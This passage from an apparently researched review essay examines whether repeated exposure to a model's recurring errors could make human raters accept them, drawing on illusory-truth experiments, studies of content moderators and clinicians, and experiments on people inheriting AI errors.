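The effect doesn't seem to depend on identical wording. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for reworded statements, with a confidence interval starting at 0.35, so an effect of zero looks unlikely. The average for exact repeats was lower, at 0.36, but the average for reworded statements is based on only 16 effects, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that rewording makes repetition more powerful. These experiments mostly used short statements, whereas a model's error may appear in the fourth paragraph of a long answer, where a rater might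 not register it.

Dash and colleagues used text that ChatGPT had reworded. They measured belief in the exact post, in the campaign's broad claim and in a related claim. People who saw the paraphrases did not differ reliably on any of these measures from people who saw word-for-word copies. The paraphrases, but not the copies, led people to think that more of the public agreed with the false claim. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, a summary of a talk on the same experiment, adds that the paraphrases increased belief among Republican participants compared with the control group. One of the two campaigns alleged that the 2020 election had been stolen from the Republican candidate, so these participants may have been readier to believe it. Findings for one subgroup are also more likely to be due to chance.

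The result on public agreement probably doesn't apply to a rater who knows that every answer comes from the same model, but it could apply to one who sees the same mistake from each of several models, since that can look like independent confirmation.

### True claims, false claims and comparisons

Repetition raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts partly because of how the experiments are designed. Researchers choose statements that participants can't judge from memory, so participants have no particular reason to resist the false ones. Researchers also usually repeat equal numbers of true and false statements.

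If only a model's errors recur, the relevant comparison is between a repeated falsehood and a new truth. Henderson and colleagues chose true and false statements that seemed about equally plausible. If repetition raised both kinds equally, a false statement that participants had just read would have scored about 0.68 points higher than a true one they had never seen. A rater who doesn't know the subject might likewise choose a familiar wrong answer over an unfamiliar right one.

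Nearly all the evidence also comes from people who rated a mix of repeated and new statements. Only five of the 366 effects compare a group that saw only repeated statements with a group that saw only new ones. Those five average 0.17, with an interval wide enough to include both no effect and an effect larger than the overall average. The design matters if ease of processing sways people only when they can contrast a statement with others that are harder to process. A rating queue with a few recurring errors among many new claims resembles the usual experiment. If a team tests successive versions of a model on the same prompts, almost everything its raters read is familiar, and the effect could be much weaker.

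When people rate repeated and new statements together, a gap could appear because the repeated statements seem truer or because the new ones seem less true by contrast. Only the first would lead raters to accept more errors. Henderson and colleagues' figures support the first explanation. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14 in all four tests, while ratings of repeated ones fell from 4.80 to 4.28. If contrast had been lowering the ratings of new statements, those ratings should have risen as the gap narrowed.

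The closest laboratory equivalent of drift is the change between a person's first and later ratings of the same statement. Ye and colleagues excluded such comparisons but cite an older meta-analysis that found a rise in rated truth of d = 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the usual comparison between old and new statements. Participants in the repeated-rating studies had to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it, which tends to weaken the effect.

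### Raters who can look things up

Unlike these participants, paid raters work for weeks or months, may lose the job if they are careless, and become familiar with a model's habits. Payment alone probably doesn't remove the effect, since Ye and colleagues cite work in which it persisted when participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. Almost all the studies come from Europe and North America, so the results may not hold for raters elsewhere.

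The most important difference is that raters can check claims, and doing so is a sign of good work. Experimenters want to know what people believe without help, so they try to stop participants from looking anything up. Hassan and Barber told participants not to, and Henderson and colleagues removed the three who admitted using technical aids. Jiang and colleagues excluded 20 of 99 people from their first experiment and 26 of 197 from their second for looking up answers.

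The experiments therefore apply most directly to claims that a rater doesn't check. If checking always exposes an error, then

false acceptance rate = (share of false claims left unchecked) × (chance of accepting an unchecked false claim).

If a rater leaves 40% of false claims unchecked and accepts 20% of those, the rater accepts 8% of all false claims. If familiarity leads the rater to accept 30% of the unchecked claims instead, the total rises to 12%. If the rater also becomes more confident and leaves 50% unchecked, it rises to 15%. The laboratory studies give some idea of how much familiarity might raise the chance of accepting an unchecked claim, but none of them measured whether people check a claim less often if they have seen it before.

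## Experiments in which people judge accuracy at first sight

The illusory truth effect nearly disappears when people judge whether a claim is true the first time they see it, instead of just reading it or sorting it by topic. Many raters' job is to check whether claims are true, so their work may protect them from the effect.

Ye and colleagues compared studies by what participants did at first exposure.

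| Task at first exposure | g | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth judgement | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Passive reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |

If repetition shifts every claim by the same amount, a rater who accepts 10% of new false claims would accept about 12% of repeated ones after first judging their truth, and 19% after first doing an unrelated task with them. The difference between tasks remained when Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Still, studies that use different first tasks often differ in other ways too, so experiments that vary only the first task are better evidence.

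### Rating truth instead of interest

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, report four such experiments. In the first, 103 online workers read 60 statements, half of them false. One group rated how interesting each statement was, and the other rated how true it was. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones from 1 to 6. The false statements contradicted facts that many people know. In the group that had first rated interest, the average truth rating was 2.85 for repeated falsehoods and 2.69 for new ones (d = 0.33). In the group that had first rated truth, the averages were 2.69 and 2.74, a difference that chance could explain.

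Truth ratings took 5.6 seconds each, compared with 4.1 for interest ratings. The extra reading time probably isn't what protected people, because Ye and colleagues found that the effect was, if anything, larger in studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds.

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, made the same comparison with real and fake news headlines. In their first experiment, with 172 people, repetition raised accuracy ratings by d = 0.33 when people had first rated the headlines for interest and by d = 0.10 when they had first rated them for truth. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small. Their second experiment, with 403 people, produced similar effects of 0.38 and 0.13, and the difference was significant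 (p < 0.001). The effect of 0.13 narrowly missed significance, so repetition may still have a small effect after people judge truth.

In that second experiment, rating truth first reduced the effect of repetition most for false headlines. On a four-point scale, repetition raised their average rating from 2.07 to 2.28 when people had first rated the headlines for interest, but only from 2.17 to 2.18 when they had first rated them for truth. That would be the ideal pattern for a rater, but Calvillo and Smelter hadn't predicted it. In their first experiment, rating truth first had, if anything, made more difference to true headlines.

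Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. They wrote advertising-style claims about invented brands, such as that a company's nutrients help reduce tiredness. In one experiment, 527 people simply read 60 of these claims, did about a minute of arithmetic, and then rated the truth of the old claims and 60 new ones. They rated the old claims as truer by about 0.54 standard deviations (calculated here from the reported test statistics). In the other experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each claim at first sight. The gap was about 0.06 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance, although the sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 0.14. Bell and colleagues ran the experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign people to read or judge, but they recruited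 both groups from the same online panel and used the same claims.

### Claims people know and claims they don't

The other three experiments by Brashier and colleagues tested whether judging truth helps people who don't know the answer. In the second, 99 students saw falsehoods about well-known facts, such as the name for deer meat, and about obscure ones, such as who was the twenty-first US president. Students who had rated the truth of statements when they first saw them accepted repeated falsehoods about well-known facts no more often than new ones (43% and 46%). But they accepted 56% of repeated falsehoods about obscure facts, compared with 51% of new ones.

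The third and fourth experiments, with 68 and 89 students, ended with a quiz to find out which facts each student knew. The table shows how much higher the students rated repeated falsehoods than new ones, on the six-point scale.

| First task | Time of test | Student knew the fact | Student didn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated interest | Immediately | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Rated truth | Immediately | −0.12 | +0.15 |
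| Rated interest | Two days later | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rated truth | Two days later | −0.09 | +0.17 |

All the positive gaps are statistically significant, but the two negative ones are not. Judging truth first removed the effect when students knew the fact, but made no visible difference when they didn't. The students who rated interest failed to use what they knew, as did the participants in Fazio and colleagues' 2015 study. Knowledge may therefore protect people mainly when something prompts them to use it. If so, a pharmacist checking drug advice should resist a recurring error about tetracycline, while a generalist doing the same task might not.

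The results for invented brands don't fit this account. Nobody could know whether those claims were true, yet judging their accuracy first still removed the effect. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, likewise found no effect ten minutes after a truth judgement, using statements that Brashier and colleagues describe as ambiguous. So judging truth first can apparently protect people for a few minutes even when they don't know the answer. It isn't clear why it didn't protect the students. One possible reason is that Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, which may have made them rely on those ratings less.

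### How long the protection lasts

Ye and colleagues write that the benefit of an initial truth judgement disappears after about two days, and cite two papers. In the first, Brashier and colleagues found the benefit intact after two days for facts that students knew. For facts they didn't know, there was no benefit in either the earlier test or the two-day test, so there was none to lose. The second, *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025), examines whether statements seem truer when people recognise them. Its abstract mentions no time limit.

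Other studies provide better evidence of fading. When Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) lengthened the interval from ten minutes to a week, the effect came back, even though participants had judged truth first. *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), which began this field, also suggests fading. The experiment used statements that few students were likely to know and held three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose although participants had judged their truth every time.

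| Claims that people judged for truth first | Time until the next judgement | Did repetition raise perceived truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods about facts they knew | None, or two days | No |
| Falsehoods about facts they didn't know | None, or two days | Yes |
| Claims about invented brands | About a minute | No |
| Ambiguous statements | Ten minutes | No |
| Ambiguous statements | One week | Yes |
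| Statements few people would know | Two weeks | Yes |

When people know the relevant fact, the protection lasts at least two days, the longest any of these experiments followed known facts. When people don't know it, any protection seems to be gone within a week.

Raters may do better than this because they often judge the same claim again before the protection has faded. The imagined medical rater, who sees the tetracycline error about twice a day, would judge it false again each time. This might prevent the effect indefinitely, or the effect might still build up slowly, as it did for Hasher's participants. The experiments above don't show which would happen, because none of their participants judged the same claim every day.

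### Why an early verdict might protect people

Brashier and colleagues think the question "is this true?" makes people search their memory. Someone judging the statement that the leopard is the fastest land animal remembers the cheetah, which keeps them from being misled when they see the statement again. Bell and colleagues favour an explanation they call truth-tagging, in which people store a verdict of "true" or "false" with the claim. When they see the claim again, they may recall the verdict and rely less on how easy the claim feels to read.

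The direct evidence for truth-tagging is weak. Some of the brand claims carried an advertising label at first exposure but not at the test. People who had judged the truth of the claims at first exposure still rated the previously labeled ones slightly lower at the test, as they would if they remembered their verdicts. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033), while the one in the reading experiment was not (p = 0.052). But the two effects were about equally small, so the experiments hardly differ on this point.

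Copying earlier answers can't explain all the protection. Calvillo and Smelter used different scales for the first and final ratings to prevent copying, and the effect still shrank. Ye and colleagues also say the protection remains after researchers control for how well participants remember the statements. But a person could still remember rejecting a claim without remembering the exact score.

Bell and colleagues also tested a third idea. Half the statements in earlier accuracy-first experiments were false, so participants may have learned that having seen a statement before was no sign of truth. If so, the mix of sources should matter. For some people, they labelled 20% of the claims as advertising and 60% as findings of scientific studies, and for others they swapped the two shares, leaving the remaining claims unlabelled. The mix made no reliable difference to how people rated old claims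 compared with new ones. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because an advertisement isn't necessarily false and people's first ratings of the two kinds of claim differed only modestly.

Under truth-tagging, a first mistake is hard to undo. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim on first reading. If the rater judges the claim afresh each time, the chance of accepting it three times in a row is less than 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the rater always repeats the first verdict, the chance is 20%. This second rater would accept the same false claims every time, but a standard experiment would find no illusory truth effect, because the rater would accept 20% of both new and repeated false claims.

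Raters also forget some verdicts. If the rater recalls half of them and accepts 30% of the remaining false claims because they feel familiar, the false acceptance rate for repeated claims rises to 25%.

Accepting a falsehood at first is a problem under the other explanation too. People are most likely to do this when they lack the relevant knowledge, and falsehoods of that kind became more believable to Brashier's students even though the students had judged their truth early on. Brashier's study and Calvillo and Smelter's both average their results over all the falsehoods, so they don't show what happened to the ones that participants accepted at first.

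### Which rating tasks resemble these experiments

Whether accuracy-first rating protects a rater should depend on what the task asks. Ye and colleagues classed tasks as unrelated to judging truth when participants rated how funny a statement was, how well they understood it or whether they would share it. Scoring an answer's tone is closer to these tasks than to judging its truth. Ye and colleagues counted rating truth along with something else as a truth judgement, so a form that asks about both accuracy and helpfulness might offer some protection.

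Some unrelated tasks may resemble truth judgements more than others do. Calvillo and Smelter compare two earlier headline studies and note that repetition had a larger effect after people rated humour than after they rated their willingness to share. They suggest that people partly consider whether a headline is true when deciding whether to share it. People choosing the more helpful of two answers could also consider truth, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. But the two headline studies differed in other ways, and a fluent wrong answer can look helpful to someone who doesn't notice the error.

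The matches in this table are inferences. None of the experiments above tested raters of language-model output.

| What the rater does | Closest laboratory condition | Likely protection against a recurring error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores tone or style | Rating humour or interest | Little |
| Looks for unsafe content | Unrelated task | Little, unless the false claim is itself the danger |
| Picks the more helpful answer | Rating willingness to share | Some, if the rater thinks about accuracy |
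| Gives a long answer one score for accuracy | Truth judgement for some claims, passive reading for others | Only for claims the rater stops to consider |
| Verifies each claim separately | Truth judgement | Good if the rater knows the fact, otherwise perhaps brief |

A single accuracy score for a model's answer may protect raters less than it appears to. Participants in the laboratory experiments judged one short statement at a time, but a model's answer can contain twenty claims. A rater who checks only the three most doubtful claims reads the other seventeen passively, and passive reading was associated with the largest average effect in the meta-analysis.

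Checking claims against a source may protect raters more than the table suggests. A rater who looks up tetracycline learns the fact that Brashier's students lacked, and should then judge claims about it like someone who already knew that fact, at least for as long as they remember it.

The order of a rater's tasks could also matter. Someone who spends a month scoring tone and then moves to fact-checking has already read the model's recurring errors many times without judging their accuracy. In the experiments, people always judged truth at the first exposure, so the results don't show whether judging a claim after dozens of exposures would work as well. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports a test of accuracy-first rating on people whose job is to review content.

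## Evidence from working moderators and clinicians

Content moderators decide which posts a social media company should remove, and they can see the same false claim many times in a week. Their work resembles rating model output, although people write most of what they review. Results from moderators are direct evidence about professional reviewers, but applying them to raters of language-model output is an inference.

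### Experiments with moderators

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. The moderators were mostly in India and the Philippines and took part during their shifts. Those in the first experiment had worked for TaskUs for at least three months.

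In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. They then filled in questionnaires and rated those 16 headlines and 32 new ones for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 6. Repeated headlines scored 0.10 points higher than new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), and the gap was similar for true and false headlines. If ratings of 4 to 6 count as "true", the moderators rated 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones as true.

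The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or about half a headline out of 16 for each moderator. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 7.1% increase, which is the relative figure. If repetition shifted every claim by the same amount, a moderator who accepts 10% of new false claims would accept about 11.5% of repeated ones. Hassan and Barber found a gap of 0.5 to 0.6 points on a scale of the same length, perhaps partly because they used trivia instead of headlines.

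The moderators still showed the effect, even though people who review content all day might be expected to consider whether a headline is true when asked only whether it is interesting. Moderators who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but across all the experiments Lin and colleagues found little evidence that analytic thinking reliably protects people from the effect of repetition.

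They next tested the effect of having people rate headlines for accuracy first. They started with members of the public in India and the Philippines, because they knew of no earlier studies of the repetition effect in non-Western countries, and then ran a second experiment with 239 other moderators. In each sample, some people first rated the 16 headlines for interest and others for accuracy. The table shows how much higher people later rated repeated false headlines than new false ones.

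| Participants | Number | Gap after rating interest (95% interval) | Gap after rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 997 | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | 1,184 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | −0.05 |
| Moderators, second experiment | 239 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) | −0.06 |

The last figure is calculated from the reported difference between the two groups of moderators. Rating accuracy first removed the effect in all three samples, as it had in most laboratory experiments that tested people within minutes. The public showed about the same effect as the moderators, so working as a moderator doesn't seem to protect people much or make them more vulnerable.

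The result for moderators is less certain than the results for the public. The difference between the two groups of moderators was 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, so the true benefit could be very small. Another 50 moderators started the second experiment but did not finish it, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. The interest group ended with 134 people and the accuracy group with 105. If the software had split all 289 starters evenly, about 40 of the 50 dropouts would have come from the accuracy group. Chance could also have made the groups uneven from the start. Lin and colleagues found no sign of unequal dropout in the public samples, and the result held when they adjusted for differences between the groups.

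The baseline effect was also weaker the second time. Among moderators who rated interest first, repetition raised ratings of true and false headlines combined by 0.06 points, with an interval that included zero. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics raised the estimate to 0.08, with an interval that excluded zero.

Lin and colleagues tested the benefit of accuracy-first rating only on false headlines. Repetition had raised belief in true and false headlines about equally, so if accuracy-first rating also prevents that rise for true headlines, it would make moderators less inclined to believe headlines in general without making them better at telling true ones from false ones.

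### From one session to months of work

The moderators saw each repeated headline once before the test, in the same session. The phrase "exposure to false claims while working as moderators" in Lin and colleagues' abstract refers to headlines in an experiment that moderators completed during a shift. Lin and colleagues did not measure how belief changes over months of reviewing, or whether moderators who believe a claim more are less likely to remove it.

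The experiments may also understate the effect. The headlines were current, so moderators may already have seen some of the "new" ones in the news or at work. That would narrow the gap between new and repeated headlines.

Rating headlines for interest may be closer to moderation than it looks. Quartz's *Facebook content moderators end up believing conspiracy theories spread on the platform* points out that Facebook's rules at the time did not prohibit most false claims. A moderator could therefore handle a false post correctly without considering whether it was true, much like a rater who looks only for unsafe content. A moderator who enforces a misinformation policy has to think about accuracy, and might be less likely to come to believe false claims.

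Four of the paper's eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*, on TaskUs' website, presents the result as a problem for which the study found an effective remedy. A moderation company has an interest in a remedy that costs almost nothing. However, Lin and colleagues registered their plans in advance and published their data and code, and the public samples gave the same result. A replication by people with no stake in the industry would still be valuable, especially one that follows moderators for months.

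### Moderators who adopted conspiracy theories

Lin and colleagues were partly responding to *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), a news report about people with much longer exposure. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator there might review up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each.

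Six moderators told Newton that their colleagues were often receptive to conspiracy theories. One former employee had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust. Another, whom Newton calls Randy, had watched many videos claiming that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were not terrorism, and had come to believe them. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators were at first horrified. As more posts arrived claiming that the survivors were actors, some moderators began to say the same. A former moderator recalled telling colleagues that they were supposed to be moderating this material.

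Randy audited other moderators' decisions, and so did a colleague who tried to persuade people that the Earth is flat. The company's accuracy score measured how often moderators and auditors agreed. If both groups come to accept the same false claim, such a score can stay high while their judgement gets worse.

People who study conspiracy theories have described something similar. Owen (2019), in Nieman Lab, reports a talk by University of Washington researcher Kate Starbird, whose team members had started to believe some of the theories they were reading about. They were examining these claims as researchers, so neither low pay nor the task of deciding what to keep or remove can fully explain the effect.

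These accounts make it plausible that long exposure changes what reviewers believe. But nobody measured the moderators' beliefs before they took the job, and Newton did not interview a random sample. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. The five workers Newton met on an official visit described a better workplace, but their boss was present.

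### Selection, stress and talk among colleagues

The believers may have held their views before they became moderators. Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019), a blog post about Newton's article, suggests that any large workplace has one or two conspiracy enthusiasts and that a reporter will find them. About 1,000 people moderated posts at the Phoenix site, so if one in 100 people already believed a particular theory, about ten moderators would have believed it even if the work had no effect. People who disliked the conspiracy talk may also have left sooner, and one of Newton's interviewees did leave partly because of it. Such departures would raise the share of believers among those who stayed even if nobody changed their mind.

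Conspiracy beliefs are usually stable, so the moderators could plausibly have held theirs before starting the job. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* followed 498 Australians and New Zealanders for six months and found that about 91% of the variation in belief was between people rather than within individuals over time. But earlier belief doesn't easily explain Randy, who described a change of mind, or the moderators who first accepted that the Parkland shooting had happened and later doubted it. If beliefs rarely change in ordinary life, several colleagues changing their minds within weeks suggests that something in their workplace was affecting them.

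Stress is one possible explanation. In a follow-up by Newton on the news site MacSurfer, the psychologist Mike Wood says that conspiracy theories become more appealing after stressful events and when people feel they lack control over their lives. He adds that research had not tested how repeated exposure to conspiracy views affects belief. The evidence on control suggests a modest effect at most. In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) surveyed 55,269 New Zealanders over four years and found only small links between changes in a person's sense of control and changes in conspiracy belief.

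Moderators, however, are under far more strain than most people. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators outside the United States and a US sample of 45 people, including data labellers and technical support workers for comparison. About a quarter of the moderators in each sample had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and more than 40% had symptoms suggesting depression. In the US sample, interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of the comparison group (d = 1.50). Randy also had a diagnosis of PTSD.

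If stress caused most of the change in moderators, raters who check a model's answers about tax or chemistry should be much less affected, because their work rarely involves watching violence. Raters who try to provoke models into producing disturbing material may be closer to the moderators. However, Gauthier and colleagues did not measure conspiracy beliefs, and the US comparison is small.

The moderators also influenced one another. The flat-Earth auditor tried to recruit colleagues. Confidentiality agreements discouraged moderators from discussing their work with friends or family, which drew them closer together. Hearing a claim from a colleague is another exposure to it, so the effects of conversation and repetition are hard to separate. A colleague's repeating the claim can also look like independent confirmation, even if the colleague got it from the same posts.

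The posts contained arguments and apparent evidence, such as a claim that a survivor looked too old to be at school. In the Fresh Air radio interview *For Facebook Content Moderators, Traumatizing Material Is A Job Hazard* (2019), Newton says the moderators were getting all their information about the Parkland shooting from the conspiracy posts. Their training covered whether a post should stay up, but did not prepare them to resist fringe ideas. They may have been reasoning from a one-sided sample rather than mistaking familiarity for truth. A rater whose only source on a subject is the model faces the same problem.

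The size of the laboratory effect also suggests that repetition was not the only cause. If the first exposure accounted for about half of the total rise, as it did for Hassan and Barber's volunteers, the moderators studied by Lin and colleagues would rate a headline only about 0.2 points higher after many exposures. That could change a verdict on a doubtful claim, but it is far too little to make someone who accepts the standard account of 11 September reject it. However, an average can hide a few people who change a great deal, and headlines are less persuasive than videos.

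A better test would measure moderators' beliefs before their first day and then randomly assign them to queues with many or few conspiracy posts. Random assignment would control for selection, and assigning whole teams would make it easier to see how much conversations among moderators contribute to changes in belief.

### A nurse practitioner who learned to predict a model

Exposure to a model seems to have improved a clinician's work at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard leads a clinic there for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Most cases resolve without surgery, but some children have an obstruction that surgeons must relieve. To identify these children, clinicians may order a nuclear scan, which involves radiation, a needle and a catheter.

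Rickard also oversaw an AI model that used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed. The hospital was running it in a silent trial, a form of blinding in which a model makes predictions about real patients but clinicians do not use them. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The clinic sees up to 100 children a month, so this meant up to 22 fewer scans a month.

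The team called this "induced belief revision" and described two forms. Data-induced revision comes from collecting and labelling data, which can give a clinician an unconscious sense of the patterns in it. Model-induced revision comes from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, until the clinician can predict its answer for a new case. The team's case study is titled *When the Model Trains You*, according to Medical Xpress' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* (2024).

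Both forms could occur in rating work, but neither is the illusory truth effect. Rickard saw different kidneys, rather than one repeated claim, and learned a rule that connected images with predictions. A rater could similarly learn a model's habits, such as a tendency to call drugs of a certain type safe, and apply them to a drug the model has never mentioned in that rater's queue.

The quality of the model affects what a person learns this way. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model classified every kidney as obstructed when the team first tried it on new patients, mainly because the new images had been through different file formats. Anyone who had learned to imitate that version would have wanted to scan every child. After the team corrected the problem and retrained the model, it identified 97% of obstructed kidneys in a second group of patients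 and correctly classified 54% of the others as unobstructed.

### What a single case can show

The SickKids case suggests that a professional can absorb a model's behaviour without relying on its advice. It concerns one person with an unusually close connection to the model, so it cannot show how often this happens or how large the effect usually is. Kwong and colleagues write that the clinical team did not see the predictions during the silent trial and that a separate research team recorded them. But Rickard oversaw the model and was the last author of that paper, so she had more opportunity than most clinicians to learn how the model behaved.

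The cause of the fall in scans is also uncertain. SickKids attributes it to Rickard's exposure to the model and says she made no other changes to her practice. But over three years she would also have seen hundreds of children and learned which of them eventually needed surgery. The patients may have changed too. Those in the first silent trial averaged 35 weeks old, compared with 61 weeks in the model's training data. Without a similar clinician who had no contact with the model, there is no way to tell how far the scan rate would have fallen anyway.

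The hospital judged the change beneficial, but the benefit depends on missed obstructions as well as avoided scans. Its account gives no figure for children whose treatment was delayed because they were not scanned. The team warned that the same process could harm care if nobody noticed and recorded it.

Cases the model gets wrong can help show whether a clinician has become better at reading ultrasounds or has learned to imitate the model. Both kinds of clinician will usually give the same answer when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the one who has improved should often disagree with it, while the imitator should repeat its error. A convincing study would compare several clinicians on cases the model gets wrong, before and after some of them had seen its output.

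*Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes a harmful counterpart. In two experiments, physicians received an AI system's incorrect classification of patients by sensitivity to a treatment. They gave the treatment more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, and judged it more effective for them. Recovery rates were the same for both types of patient, and in the second experiment the treatment had no effect. Most physicians did not use the recoveries they saw to correct the classification. Unlike Rickard, they could see the system's answer when they made their decisions, so the experiments don't show whether its influence would have lasted once it was removed.

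## Experiments on people who work with AI output

Experimenters can have people work with an AI system, then take it away and test whether its influence remains. Nobody is known to have done this with raters who repeatedly read the same false claim. Existing experiments used simulated diagnoses, pictures of faces and labels for interview quotes. They show changes in judgement that can have causes other than the illusory truth effect.

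AI output could plausibly change people's judgement in four ways. Repetition can make a particular claim feel familiar. People may follow a suggestion because it is on the screen, in which case its influence should end when it disappears. They may learn a rule from the system's answers and apply it to new cases, as the nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard seems to have done with ultrasound images. A confident style can also make a claim convincing on first reading. Several of these can operate at once, but an experiment's design often rules some out.

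### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image was a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells in random positions. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for the disease, and for the other half it was negative. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before continuing.

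Some participants then classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI system, which put a "positive" or "negative" label above each one. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. The first ten samples participants saw all had correct labels.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone (d = 0.59). The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase to test the effect of removing or introducing the AI. The table gives the error rates on the critical samples.

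| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Error rates on every other kind of sample were 5% or lower, so the participants were neither careless nor confused about the rule. They made the AI's mistake in particular, and many kept making it without the AI. This is bias inheritance, in which people repeat an AI system's systematic errors after they stop using it. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made more than three times as many of these errors as people who never had. In the third, their error rate hardly fell when they worked without the AI. It isn't clear why the error persisted more in that experiment.

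Vicente and Matute expected people who began without the AI to resist it later. These participants got 93% of the critical samples right on their own, but once they started using the AI, they did no better than people who had used it from the start. That seems to conflict with the accuracy-first experiments, in which judging truth first protected people who knew the facts. But in those experiments, nothing on the screen recommended the wrong answer when people decided.

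Noticing some of the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent these errors either. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes in its output, as did 81% of participants in the third. The average of 35% had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which suggests that many participants made almost none of these errors while others followed the AI nearly every time.

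Advice-taking explains the errors people made while the AI was present well, but the errors they made afterwards look more like rule learning. No two images were identical, so participants can't have formed a belief about a particular image by seeing it repeatedly. They also carried the AI's mistake over to a new kind of sample. The unaided phase included five samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which have no correct answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category that matched its error, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65.

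Vicente and Matute also consider whether people who have relied on an AI need time to start looking carefully again. This could explain some of the remaining errors, but not the results for the evenly split samples, because looking carefully at those gives no answer.

Raters might inherit a model's rule in the same way, but the participants here were judging an invented disease with nothing at stake and had no sources to consult. Vicente and Matute write of a long-term influence on behaviour, but the unaided phase took place in the same short session as the aided one. A small change to their task, showing some of the critical images many times and others only once, would test whether repetition adds to the error. The AI's rule would apply equally to both sets, so any extra error on the repeated images would come from repetition.

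### Warnings about AI error

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test a simple remedy. In the first experiment, 175 students read an introduction to the AI which stated that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, stated that 80% were correct, or gave no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%. The second experiment, with 198 people online, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group who read the warning but never used the AI.

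| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
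| Third | General warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

All the error rates are for the class of sample that the AI always got wrong. The rates for the second experiment are averages across two subgroups of about equal size.

Every comparison in the table favours the warned group, but some of the differences are statistically weak. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong differed reliably from students who read no figure, but only in the later part of the AI phase. They never differed reliably from students who read that 80% were correct, so the evidence that the framing itself matters is weak. The second experiment gives the clearest evidence for warning people, since warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones in both phases (p = 0.005 for the overall difference).

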